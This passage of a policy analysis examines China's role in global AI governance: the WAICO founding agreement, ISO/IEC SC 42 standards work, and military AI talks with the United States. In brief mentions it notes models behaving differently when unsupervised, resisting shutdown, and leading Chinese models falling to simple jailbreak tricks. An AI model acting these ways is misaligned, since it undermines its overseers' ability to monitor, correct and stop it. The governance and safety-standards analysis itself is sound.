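Later reports put the membership at either 29 or 38, mostly because they refer to different dates. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Sputnik (2026). These eight countries brought the total from 29 to 37. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members by 10 November, but it is unclear which country was the 38th. Some Russian outlets were still reporting 29 that month.

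The Chinese foreign ministry calls the signatories founding members, but strictly speaking, a signature does not make a state a member. The agreement enters into force only after three states have ratified it, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti (2026).

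It is unclear whether a third state followed. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. China counts 38 founding members of WAICO, but as few as two may have legally committed themselves.

### The founding agreement

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions by consensus at plenary sessions, which require two-thirds of the members to be present. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted voting.

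With 38 members, WAICO would need 26 to attend a vote, and 18 of those could carry a decision. If all 38 voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. On paper, at least, China gave up a power in WAICO that it kept in the AIIB, its development bank, where it holds about a quarter of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone.

The voting rules work less well if few states ratify. The Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and the states that ratify early could settle them before most signatories have a vote. Magliveras was right to worry about this. He warned that with three members, two could meet and one could decide, though this could happen only if the other state at the meeting abstained, because two-thirds of two votes is more than one.

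The Council elects its chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so other regions can expect a turn. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. The head of the Secretariat may matter more than the chairperson, because the permanent staff in Shanghai will prepare the papers and run the projects between the Council's annual sessions. Members that care about fairness should look closely at how that person is chosen and where the staff come from.

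Members pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also consider members' level of development. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A body with poor members and one rich host could come to depend on such contributions. If Chinese companies paid for the projects, the equal votes on the Council would matter less.

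Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no political conditions. The Council decides on applications, so unlike at the Global Partnership on AI, a single hostile member could not keep an applicant out. A member that wants to leave must give a year's written notice and pay any outstanding dues.

The table compares these rules with what China asks for elsewhere, such as in its 2023 Initiative. China (2025) submitted that Initiative again to a UN commission four months after proposing WAICO.

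| What China asks of others | WAICO's rule | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights whatever a country's size or social system | Open to all states | The Council can turn an applicant down |
| Equal decision-making | Consensus, then a two-thirds majority | A few early members could fix the procedures |
| More voice for developing countries | Elected chair, with regard to geography | The chair's powers are undefined, and the staff work in Shanghai |
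| An equal part in writing the rules | The founders signed an agreement that China had initiated | Later members accept the text as it stands |
| No exclusive groups | No political conditions | Few rich democracies are likely to apply |

WAICO does well by China's standards, and better than the clubs that China complains about. It is weakest on drafting. It is unclear how much the other founders changed the text, and the eight states that signed at the end of July cannot have changed it. A country that joins now would be accepting rules that others wrote, which is what China objects to in the G7's Hiroshima Process.

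China also borrowed some of the clubs' vocabulary. On the evening of the signing, Wang Yi told Pakistan's foreign minister that China had worked with "like-minded countries" to set up the organization, according to 吳 in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. A British minister had used the same phrase in 2023 to explain why China might have to miss some sessions at Bletchley.

### What China offered in Shanghai

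Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the signing. He called WAICO a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and listed what China would provide. Caixin Global gives the main items:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
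- an AI system called Mazu, which warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries

China makes these offers to developing countries and their regional groups, whether or not they belong to WAICO. Nigeria did not sign in July, but it belongs to the African Union and could presumably use a centre that China sets up with the Union. The offers are also modest. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or about seven for each member of the Group of 77. If each place cost 10,000 dollars, an invented figure, the whole five-year programme would cost 50 million dollars, while Xinhua valued China's core AI industries at about 175 billion dollars in 2025. A government interested only in exports could easily justify that expense, so the offers are not evidence that China is making a sacrifice for status.

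Some partners want more than training. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power. China can share open-weight models, but computing power is harder to share while its own companies are short of advanced chips.

The agreement tasks WAICO with matching supply and demand among its members, which could help a ministry in Phnom Penh find a supplier. It also covers training, open-source software, and the alignment of national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The main advantage members have over outsiders is a say in how WAICO carries out these tasks, along with a chance to hold office or host part of the organization. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has already offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

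### Serious risks from AI

InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi also asked for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that he opposed stretching the concept of national security or putting one country's security above that of others. A column in The Business Times' *Waico* described the remark about national security as an obvious rebuttal of US policy. China's own concept of security is broad enough to cover what a chatbot may say about the Party, so Xi seems to object to how other governments use theirs.

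Xi promised that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but this promise was about domestic regulation and gave WAICO nothing to enforce.

The founding agreement, which covers only civilian AI, names safety among WAICO's purposes. Members are to address the risks of AI together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. But none of the functions Magliveras lists is specifically about testing models, investigating accidents or warning members about dangerous capabilities. WAICO's work on common governance rules and standards could include these activities if the Council chose.

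Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty. This is speculation, because he does not identify an article that would let the Council bind a member against its will. In November China was still speaking of getting WAICO into operation, so there is no record yet of how it handles serious risks.

WAICO's membership limits what it could do about the most advanced models. The companies building them are almost all American or Chinese, and the United States has not joined. A limit on training that applied only within WAICO would therefore restrict Chinese companies and hardly anyone else. This gives China a reason not to propose one, however worried its leaders are about these models.

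WAICO could have more effect on safety through what its members buy. Most of them will buy or download AI rather than develop frontier models. They could agree that their ministries and hospitals should use only models that have passed certain tests, and publish the results. American and Chinese developers would face the same requirement. The first results might embarrass China, since simple tricks have worked on leading Chinese models, so such an agreement would also show how far the other members can steer the organization.

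### Who joined and who stayed out

Of the 37 signatories identifiable from the list in 360.ru (2026) and later announcements, 13 are in Africa and five are in Latin America or the Caribbean. Most of the rest are in Asia, and three (Russia, Belarus and Serbia) are in Europe. No member of the G7 or the EU has signed.

WAICO's membership extends beyond China's political allies. Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Senegal are democracies with close ties to Western governments. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China. These countries evidently don't see joining WAICO as choosing between China and the West.

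Much of the Global South also remains outside WAICO, including most members of the Group of 77. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference, but fewer than a third of them signed that week. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among the known signatories, so the idea that WAICO grew out of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which Magliveras mentions, fits only part of the list. Thailand was not among the signatories either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference.

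A country may stay out for ordinary reasons, such as slow approval at home or doubts about whether another organization is worth the dues. India has a stronger motive than most to stay out, since it also wants to speak for the Global South on AI and hosted its own summit five months earlier.

Members have their own reasons for joining. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help promote Russian AI products in foreign markets, according to Interfax (2026). The Russian foreign ministry wanted WAICO to treat the UN as the central forum on AI, Rambler (2026) reported. Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council but not in WAICO, which gives it an interest in keeping WAICO subordinate to the UN.

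Just before Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China welcomed other countries to WAICO, including the United States, and that the two leading AI powers could compete and cooperate at the same time. The *South China Morning Post* reported on the article and noted that observers consider WAICO a competitor to the American-led Pax Silica, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

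The status account predicts Xie's invitation to the United States, but he risked very little by making it. Two months earlier, the United States had told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI, so it would almost certainly refuse, and refusing would make it look uncooperative. Xie's article, as reported, did not offer the United States a part in revising the rules or a turn as chair. Such an offer would have put China's own leading role at risk, and would be much better evidence for the status account.

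### Exclusion, exports or few obligations

One explanation for WAICO is that China built it because others had shut it out of leadership. The timing suggests this, since the network of safety institutes was founded without China in November 2024 and China proposed WAICO eight months later. Mukherjee explained the AIIB in much the same way.

But none of WAICO's listed functions replaces the work of the bodies that left China out. The safety institutes share methods for testing advanced models, and CnAISDA is a much closer counterpart to them. WAICO covers training, standards and access to technology, which is an odd response if China's grievance was exclusion from safety work. Exclusion may have made Beijing want its own body without determining what that body would do.

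Exports and influence explain WAICO's functions better. China is by far the largest AI developer among the signatories, so it gains most from a platform that connects buyers with suppliers. If members aligned their technical standards with Chinese practice, Chinese products would become easier to install and American ones slightly harder. The column in The Business Times argued that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any official authority, and this seems right. An engineer who learns on Chinese models in a Chinese training programme may keep using them even if no rule requires it.

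Commercial interest doesn't fully explain why China founded the organization. China could have sold AI to these countries without one, as it already does with telecoms equipment, and avoided having to consult a Council. Creating a Council in which it can lose a vote makes commercial sense mainly if this reassures customers who worry about depending on one supplier. That is plausible, especially for governments that have watched Washington cut off access to chips, but it means that China is offering buyers fair treatment as well as technology.

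A wish to avoid obligations explains the agreement's design, which has no inspections, no duty to share test results and, as far as is known, no limit on what members may build. The security account predicted that China would keep inspection out of any body it founded, and so far it has. But avoiding obligations can hardly explain why China founded WAICO, because doing nothing would have brought even fewer. At most, China may have wanted a body it could point to when others ask it to join a stricter arrangement.

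The low threshold for entry into force has a similar practical appeal. China needed only two partners to declare the organization in operation, and it already had 28 co-signatories. Leaders who had staked their prestige on WAICO would want to minimize the risk of outright failure, given the damage at home that Tan and colleagues found.

### Why not use the UN?

WAICO is hard to explain by status because China already considers the UN a legitimate forum for AI. If China finds the UN open and fair, Mukherjee's theory predicts that it will cooperate there, and it has no need to build another body. In its June white paper, China warned other states against "reinventing the wheel". Five weeks later, it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

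The timing makes China's decision harder to explain. Li Qiang proposed WAICO a month before the UN General Assembly agreed on its scientific panel and dialogue, when the negotiations were nearly over. China could have waited to see how the panel and dialogue worked. It could also have funded a large UN training programme. More than 20 countries, including China, have joined a capacity-building network that the UN started, and Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

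China says WAICO and the UN process complement each other. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN process, and Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. The claim has some merit, since the UN's AI bodies review research and hold discussions, while WAICO is supposed to run projects. UN agencies are also short of money, and a new organization with 38 willing members can probably move faster than one with 193. These advantages would appeal equally to a government that cared only about results, so they aren't evidence that status mattered.

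The best status-based explanation for why China founded its own body is that the UN offers it more fair treatment than leadership. China has an equal vote in the General Assembly, but smaller countries led the negotiations on the panel and chaired the dialogue, and custom bars China from the Assembly's presidency. China initiated the new organization and hosts it in Shanghai, where presidents and prime ministers come to it. Guterres's presence at the founding lent it some of the UN's legitimacy.

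This answer is a problem for Mukherjee's theory, which is about equality with the great powers. China already had equality in the UN's AI bodies, since the United States is no better placed to chair them. If China founded WAICO for status, it was seeking a rank above the other members, or admiration from developing countries instead of recognition by the West. Larson and Shevchenko's idea of social creativity, in which a state claims distinction in a field it chooses, describes this better.

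Control over projects explains the choice at least as well. A contribution to a UN fund would have paid for training that UN officials designed, possibly with American or European software. Through WAICO, China can propose the projects, and Chinese companies will be well placed to supply members.

The first appointments should help distinguish these motives. If China takes the most visible posts, such as the first chair, but lets an independent Secretariat choose projects and suppliers openly, prestige is more likely its aim. If it leaves the chair to Kazakhstan or Brazil but fills the senior posts in the Secretariat, it probably cares more about what the organization does. The AIIB's record suggests China may not share both the chair and the senior posts, since every president of the bank so far has been Chinese.

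## Technical standards: open procedures and commercial gain

WAICO's members are supposed to align their technical standards, but most international AI standards come from older bodies that follow detailed procedures and attract little publicity. A standard is a published agreement on how to define, build, test or manage something. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires it. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. ISO and the IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, set it up in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology.

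SC 42 is a useful test of China's motives because its rules treat China much like any other member, and few people in China will ever hear about its votes. A government that mainly wants praise at home gains little from a standard on data quality, but companies can gain or lose a market because of one. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021) wrote that the choice of an international specification can "profoundly impact the fortunes of technologies, companies, and nations".

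If the economic account is right, Chinese effort would therefore be greatest on the standards that most affect sales. Under the status account, China would respect even decisions that go against it, and under the security account, it would guard its control of content.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

Each country's national standards body casts one vote in SC 42. China's body, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), is a government agency, while the American one, ANSI, is a private organization. Each body prepares its positions in a domestic "mirror committee". China's committee had 602 member companies in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

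An AI standard usually takes two to three years and goes through five stages:

1. A national body or a working group writes a proposal with a scope, a justification, a timetable and a named project leader.
2. The members vote on it in a twelve-week ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five countries must promise to send experts.
3. Experts in a working group write the drafts. Countries nominate them, but they speak for themselves, and a project editor keeps the text.
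4. The members comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it.
5. The members vote on the final text. A full international standard needs two-thirds of the active members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A technical specification, a less formal document for subjects that are still changing, needs only the two-thirds.

The ITU and the IEEE differ in who votes on standards. Companies can join the ITU and make proposals, but only governments vote on standards that have regulatory consequences. In the IEEE, engineers or companies join a project directly, and a standard needs approval from three-quarters of those who vote, regardless of their country. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) classes the ITU, ISO and the IEC as formal standards organizations and the IEEE as "quasi-formal". Chinese experts use both kinds. Besides its work for SC 42, China's mirror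 committee lists a series of IEEE standards on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things.

### Who leads in SC 42

The United States holds the most senior administrative post in SC 42. ANSI provides the secretariat, which organizes ballots and records the results, and Wael Diab chairs the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Below the chair, convenors run the working groups for three-year terms, and editors write up what the experts agree. Members also lead by choosing which projects to propose, since a standard must be proposed before anyone can shape it.

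China held few of these posts when the committee met at Versailles in October 2024. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the members thanked 12 convenors, one of them Chinese. They also reappointed editors to 27 posts, of which two went to Chinese experts and four each to German, British and Japanese experts.

As of December 2025, Chinese experts convened two of SC 42's five main working groups, on data and on computational methods, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Ireland also had two, including the group on trustworthiness, which handles most safety questions. Ireland is much smaller than China, so their equal share suggests that the working groups are open to newcomers, though the same may not be true of SC 42's top posts.

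The Versailles record also shows how members treat Chinese proposals. Members decided whether to put six new projects to a ballot. Britain and the United States objected to the Chinese-edited one, a common format for describing machine-learning models, but each objected to four of the six projects. An Indian proposal on the quality of generated data drew four objections. The Chinese project went ahead, though it may have met some extra caution, since seven countries abstained, more than on any other project.

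China is not listed as objecting to or abstaining on any of the 34 resolutions so, as in the UN votes on AI, it did not have to accept a defeat.

### Counting Chinese participation

Published counts give very different impressions of China's influence because they measure different things. SESEC's *Participation in ISO* counted the secretariats of 100 ISO committees whose work relates to digital technology. SESEC (2025) repeated figures from China's national committee on information technology, which has an interest in reporting growth. The largest numbers come from the State Council Information Office. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) cited them in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* as a sign of China's ambition.

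| Measure | Period | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariats of 100 digital committees in ISO | 2021 | 7 | United States: 24 percent |
| JTC 1 standards published under Chinese leadership | 2021 to mid-2025 | 69 | 32 in 2016–2020 |
| New JTC 1 projects proposed by China | 2021 to mid-2025 | 57 | 36 in the previous period |
| SC 42 documents under Chinese leadership | To December 2025 | 6 published, 5 in progress | No figure for other countries |
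| Proposals to all ISO and IEC committees | 2025 | 505 | No figure for other countries |
| International standards China sought to lead | 2025 | 285 | Fewer in 2024 |

The figure of 505 is weak evidence about AI because it covers every subject on which ISO and the IEC work, from screws to medical devices, and a proposal may be a whole new standard or something much smaller. In SC 42, the AI subcommittee, China had led 11 projects in eight years. The secretariat count is old, but it is evidence that China does not run these bodies, since China belonged to all 100 committees and administered only seven.

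China is nonetheless catching up quickly. Its mirror committee recruited 23 more experts for SC 42 in 2024, bringing the total to 106. In July 2025 it planned to submit more proposals, turn Chinese standards into international ones and take leading roles on AI governance, trustworthiness and data. The list does not include the secretariat or the chair, the two posts that would matter most to a government seeking visible equality with the United States.

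### Do Chinese delegates vote together?

Critics say the Chinese state directs its companies' votes. A think-tank paper quoted by Defense One (2021) described a strategy of placing Chinese nationals in senior posts and "pushing Chinese companies to vote for Chinese proposals". *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* records testimony by US officials that Huawei's growing number of posts might lead to standards that disadvantage American companies.

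This kind of bloc voting can't decide a ballot in SC 42, where China has one vote however many experts it sends. A large delegation can write more drafts and comments than a small one, and can tire out the others in a working group, but China still needs other countries' votes to win a ballot. Company blocs matter more in bodies where each company votes, such as some IEEE projects and 3GPP, the association that writes standards for mobile networks.

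The best-known Chinese split happened in 3GPP. In 2016 its members were choosing how 5G phones should correct transmission errors, and a proposal needed more than 71 percent of the votes. Huawei backed a method called Polar code, while Qualcomm and others preferred an older one, LDPC. The Chinese computer and phone maker Lenovo voted for LDPC at two meetings, as did many other Chinese companies, according to Lenovo vice president Huang Ying in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. Huang said the debate was mainly technical and that companies followed their own interests rather than the nation's.

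Huang's account is not neutral, since he was defending his employer because Chinese online media had reported Lenovo's votes against Huawei. The public evidently does sometimes notice standards votes, at least when they can be presented as betrayal. Such criticism may make a company hesitate to vote against a Chinese rival again. The split shows that Chinese companies did not always vote together in 2016, but it is poor evidence of what they would do now.

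ITIF (2021) looked more broadly at 5G, counting declared patents, technical submissions and leading posts in the ITU and 3GPP. It thought American officials had good reason to be wary of unfair tactics but not to change their standards policy dramatically. It warned that a stronger US government presence could encourage more such tactics or drive China towards its own standards bodies. No comparable study of votes settles the question for AI standards, and SC 42's resolutions record countries' objections, not companies'.

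### An Alibaba proposal on the risks of generative AI

One Chinese project in SC 42 deals directly with AI safety. In April 2024 SAC proposed guidance on the risks of generative AI, to be led by An Qing of Alibaba. SAC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) argues that existing standards gave general advice on AI risk but did not cover the specific risks of generative systems or say who should deal with them. It requests a technical specification rather than a full standard, with publication planned for January 2027.

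The working group on trustworthiness, under its Irish convenor, had an outline by June. Its drafters wanted developers to consider whether a model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent "uncontrollable model autonomy", such as a model learning to behave differently when unsupervised. The outline came three months before TC260 published the first version of China's own AI risk framework. Experts from other countries may have contributed some of the wording, but a Chinese company was leading international work on loss of control before the subject was established in Chinese policy.

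SC 42's members voted on the project from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. By then the committee had become the proposer, though An was still to lead the work, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024). The members approved the project, and it began on 12 February 2025, according to *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. It seems to have missed its target of a committee draft by that August, because SESEC still listed it at an earlier stage in December. By May 2026 it had reached the committee draft and still needed a final vote.

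Alibaba has commercial reasons to write about safety. According to the proposal, large companies will gain more "public trust and market acceptance", and smaller ones will gain new business in testing and auditing. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad and publishes open-weight models, so a recognized way to manage their risks would help it reassure foreign customers. The specification will also place little burden on Alibaba, because it is guidance that companies can ignore without breaking any rule.

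In April 2024 SC 42 published the result of an earlier Chinese-led project, a technical specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable, with Xiaoqi Cao of China as editor. ISO (2024) describes a framework for observing a system's state, handing control from one party to another, and dealing with uncertainty during the handover. This is useful for engineers designing robots or vehicles that a person may need to take over, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether an advanced language model would resist shutdown.

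### Does China export its political rules?

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China's AI governance spreads the Party's political preferences abroad. Under a domestic security requirement, TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes political content. If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese models would already comply. American companies would have to build censored versions of their models, leave the market or accept damage to their reputations.

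The outline of the Alibaba-led guidance gives this worry some basis. In a clause on accuracy, the drafters asked for generated content to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". The first half of that phrase resembles China's domestic requirement that chatbots reflect "core socialist values". A government could cite such a clause to defend censorship, especially since WTO rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. TC260 writes the domestic content rules. It is also China's mirror committee for international work on information security, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), so the same people could bring ideas from the domestic rules into the international work.

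But the outline was an early text, and any delegation could ask to change it. The same drafters warned against "value lock-in" and wanted content to suit a society's various preferences, which is hard to reconcile with enforcing one official view. Britain's frequent objections at Versailles also suggest that a clause on political speech would be noticed.

Chinese experts don't seem to expect to use the international standard for censorship. In December 2025 Alibaba Cloud staff presented a Chinese national standard on the same subject, built on the framework of the ISO standard. They said that the ISO specifications themselves were unlikely to suit China, and that their changes would be too large for the national standard to count as an adoption of the ISO one. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish it before the international version was finished. The Chinese government can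 put its content rules in national standards, which it controls, and leave them out of an international standard that needs votes from countries such as Germany and South Korea.

The ITU may be a better channel for political proposals, because governments rather than engineers have the final say there. The best-known case is New IP, a set of Chinese proposals for redesigning the internet's basic protocols. OXIL recounts that the proposals alarmed Western officials because the new system would not have worked with the existing one. Defense One quoted a similar fear about AI, that China might "push for a standard that enables greater surveillance", but this was a warning about a possible standard rather than one China had already obtained.

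Wong and Fedasiuk themselves consider standards bodies a less important channel for spreading China's political rules than infrastructure sales. A ministry that buys its data centre, models and advice from Chinese companies may copy Chinese rules for convenience, without any vote in a standards body. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, which don't require it to persuade Britain or the United States. The danger of political rules spreading is therefore real, but it lies mostly outside SC 42.

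### Leadership, revenue or numbers

Nine of the 11 Chinese-led projects in SC 42 concern data, computing methods, hardware, performance or the description of models, and only two are mainly about safety. The nine give companies a shared vocabulary and make it easier to combine or compare products. This fits the economic account, since Chinese companies sell cloud computing, chips and models. The pattern is similar in other industries. The chief information officer of Hisense, which makes televisions, told China Daily (2025) that the company had led or taken part in 70 international standards, most notably on displays.

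Leadership and revenue are hard to separate as motives here, because China's projects largely match the subjects of the two working groups its experts convene. Convenors may attract projects from their own country, or a country that brings many projects may earn the convenorship. The guidance on generative AI helps a little to separate the two motives. China brought it to a group with an Irish convenor whose term runs to 2027, so the lack of the convenorship did not deter Alibaba.

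China looks for vacant posts in new fields. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that China promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing at the meeting, and that the Chinese expert Pan Gang became the group's convenor. Neuromorphic computing uses chips modelled on nerve cells, which bring in little revenue yet. A desire for status could explain China's interest, but so could the hope of escaping its dependence on Nvidia.

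Official targets and payments may also inflate the number of proposals. China's industry ministry set a target of helping to develop at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, which officials can meet without producing anything that others use. Some Chinese local governments have paid companies that lead the development of international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk note a debate about whether the growing totals reflect real skill or "volume-maximizing gamesmanship".

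In JTC 1, China's published standards more than doubled between the two periods, while its new projects rose by 58 percent. If companies filed proposals mainly to collect rewards, proposals should have grown faster than published standards. This is only a rough check, because work on some of the standards published since 2021 began earlier, and publication doesn't prove that anyone uses them. Still, rewards for sheer numbers don't explain China's record in SC 42, where it has led a moderate number of projects and finished more than half of them.

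China contributes a great deal to writing SC 42's standards but is less active in adopting them. By July 2025 the Chinese group responsible for international work had adopted two, on terminology and on how organizations manage AI, and planned to adopt more. When China published its own standard on AI risk management that October, its drafters took the description of the process from an ISO document but devised their own method of assessment. China follows SC 42's standards more selectively than Mukherjee's theory would suggest for such an open and fair body.

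China has also left some safety work to others. In April 2026 Singapore brought SC 42 a proposal for testing generative AI, which experts from more than 35 national bodies discussed, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. None of the 11 Chinese-led projects listed in December 2025 set out a method for testing models for dangerous abilities. China later proposed a global standard of that kind, for cybersecurity, but announced it at the UN in July 2026, where more governments would hear about it.

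## Military AI and talks with the United States: how far equal standing leads

Governments risk more by accepting rules on military AI than by accepting technical standards for AI, which mostly don't affect their armed forces. China's standing in this field is also unusually high. It can block any agreement in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, and it is one of only two parties in talks with Washington. If equal treatment makes China willing to accept burdensome limits, these negotiations should provide some evidence of it.

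### A ban that would cover few weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so China can block a text as easily as the United States or Russia can. The institution is fair and reasonably open by Mukherjee's criteria, and his theory predicts that China would accept some limits there even if they hurt its material interests.

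In April 2018 China told the other members that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a working paper four years later, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They carry out their whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
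- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it complies with the laws of war and people can suspend it at any time.

China's paper is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, a drone that picked its own targets would be acceptable as long as its operator could call it back. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate killing, so China would give up very little by supporting such a ban. The United States and Russia have also resisted a broad treaty, so China has not had to block one alone.

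China has accepted another limit under the same convention that required it to give up more. In 1995, the Chinese state company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight. The convention's members agreed to ban blinding lasers that year, and China accepted the ban in 1998, more than ten years before the United States did. Equal terms may have helped persuade China, and the ban required no inspections. But these lasers had little military importance. AI matters much more to the Chinese armed forces, which want it to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

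China was also cautious in the UN General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The members mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but China was among the 11 countries that abstained. It has argued that the subject belongs in the Geneva talks.

China can be outvoted in the UN General Assembly, but it can block decisions in the Geneva talks on weapons. Although it praises equal votes on AI in general, its preference for discussing weapons in Geneva suggests that it values a veto more when its armed forces are involved.

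### Three summits on responsible military AI

The summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) began in 2023 as a less formal alternative to the Geneva talks. Governments can choose whether to endorse each summit's final text, which is not binding.

| Summit | Hosts | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | A general call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
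| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain | A more detailed "Blueprint for Action", including a clause on nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Principles on human responsibility, command, testing and oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's access seems to have changed little between the 2023 and 2024 summits. Each time, the hosts invited it, prepared the text and asked for endorsements. If anything, the process became more open in 2024, when Singapore and Kenya became co-hosts and officials held regional workshops beforehand. Yet China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, the opposite of what the status account predicts.

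The content had changed more. In the Seoul text, governments called for human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, including those that inform it. This could cover software that analyses radar signals or ranks possible targets. The wording was close to a 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France, so China may have disliked the clause's origin as well as its scope. China also didn't endorse the declaration on military AI that the United States had launched at the summit in The Hague.

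In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles, and China and the United States both refused. The American refusal makes China's harder to interpret, since China had no reason to accept a restraint that its main military rival had turned down.

China was more cooperative in the General Assembly. In late 2024 it voted for a resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two summits, about three months after declining to endorse the Seoul text. The resolution was less demanding than that text, since it mainly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report. China's equal vote in the Assembly might also explain the difference, but equal procedure alone can't explain its choices, because a year earlier it had abstained there on a similarly mild request about autonomous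 weapons.

### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials from the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The two sides were formally equal. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese account. China used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry and to repeat its view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" discussion of AI risk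 and safety.

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Nearly a year later, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still described the results as modest.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the talks drifted towards politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials. But both governments listed China's science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulate AI, among the participants. The mismatch must therefore have been in who spoke for those offices or what their instructions were.

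China put the meeting under Yang, who handles relations with the United States as head of the department for North America and Oceania. If China had mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories test their models, it would probably have chosen someone else. The choice of Yang fits a wish for standing, but his protest about restrictions fits the economic account just as well. China lost nothing by protesting, and there is no sign that it gained anything.

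### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The talks led to a result six months later, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither promised to let the other verify its compliance.

China had declined to endorse the Seoul text and its nuclear clause only two months before the Lima statement. In Seoul it would have been one of dozens of governments endorsing a document the hosts had prepared, while in Lima its president made the statement jointly with the American president. This is some of the better evidence that equal standing affects what China will say about military AI.

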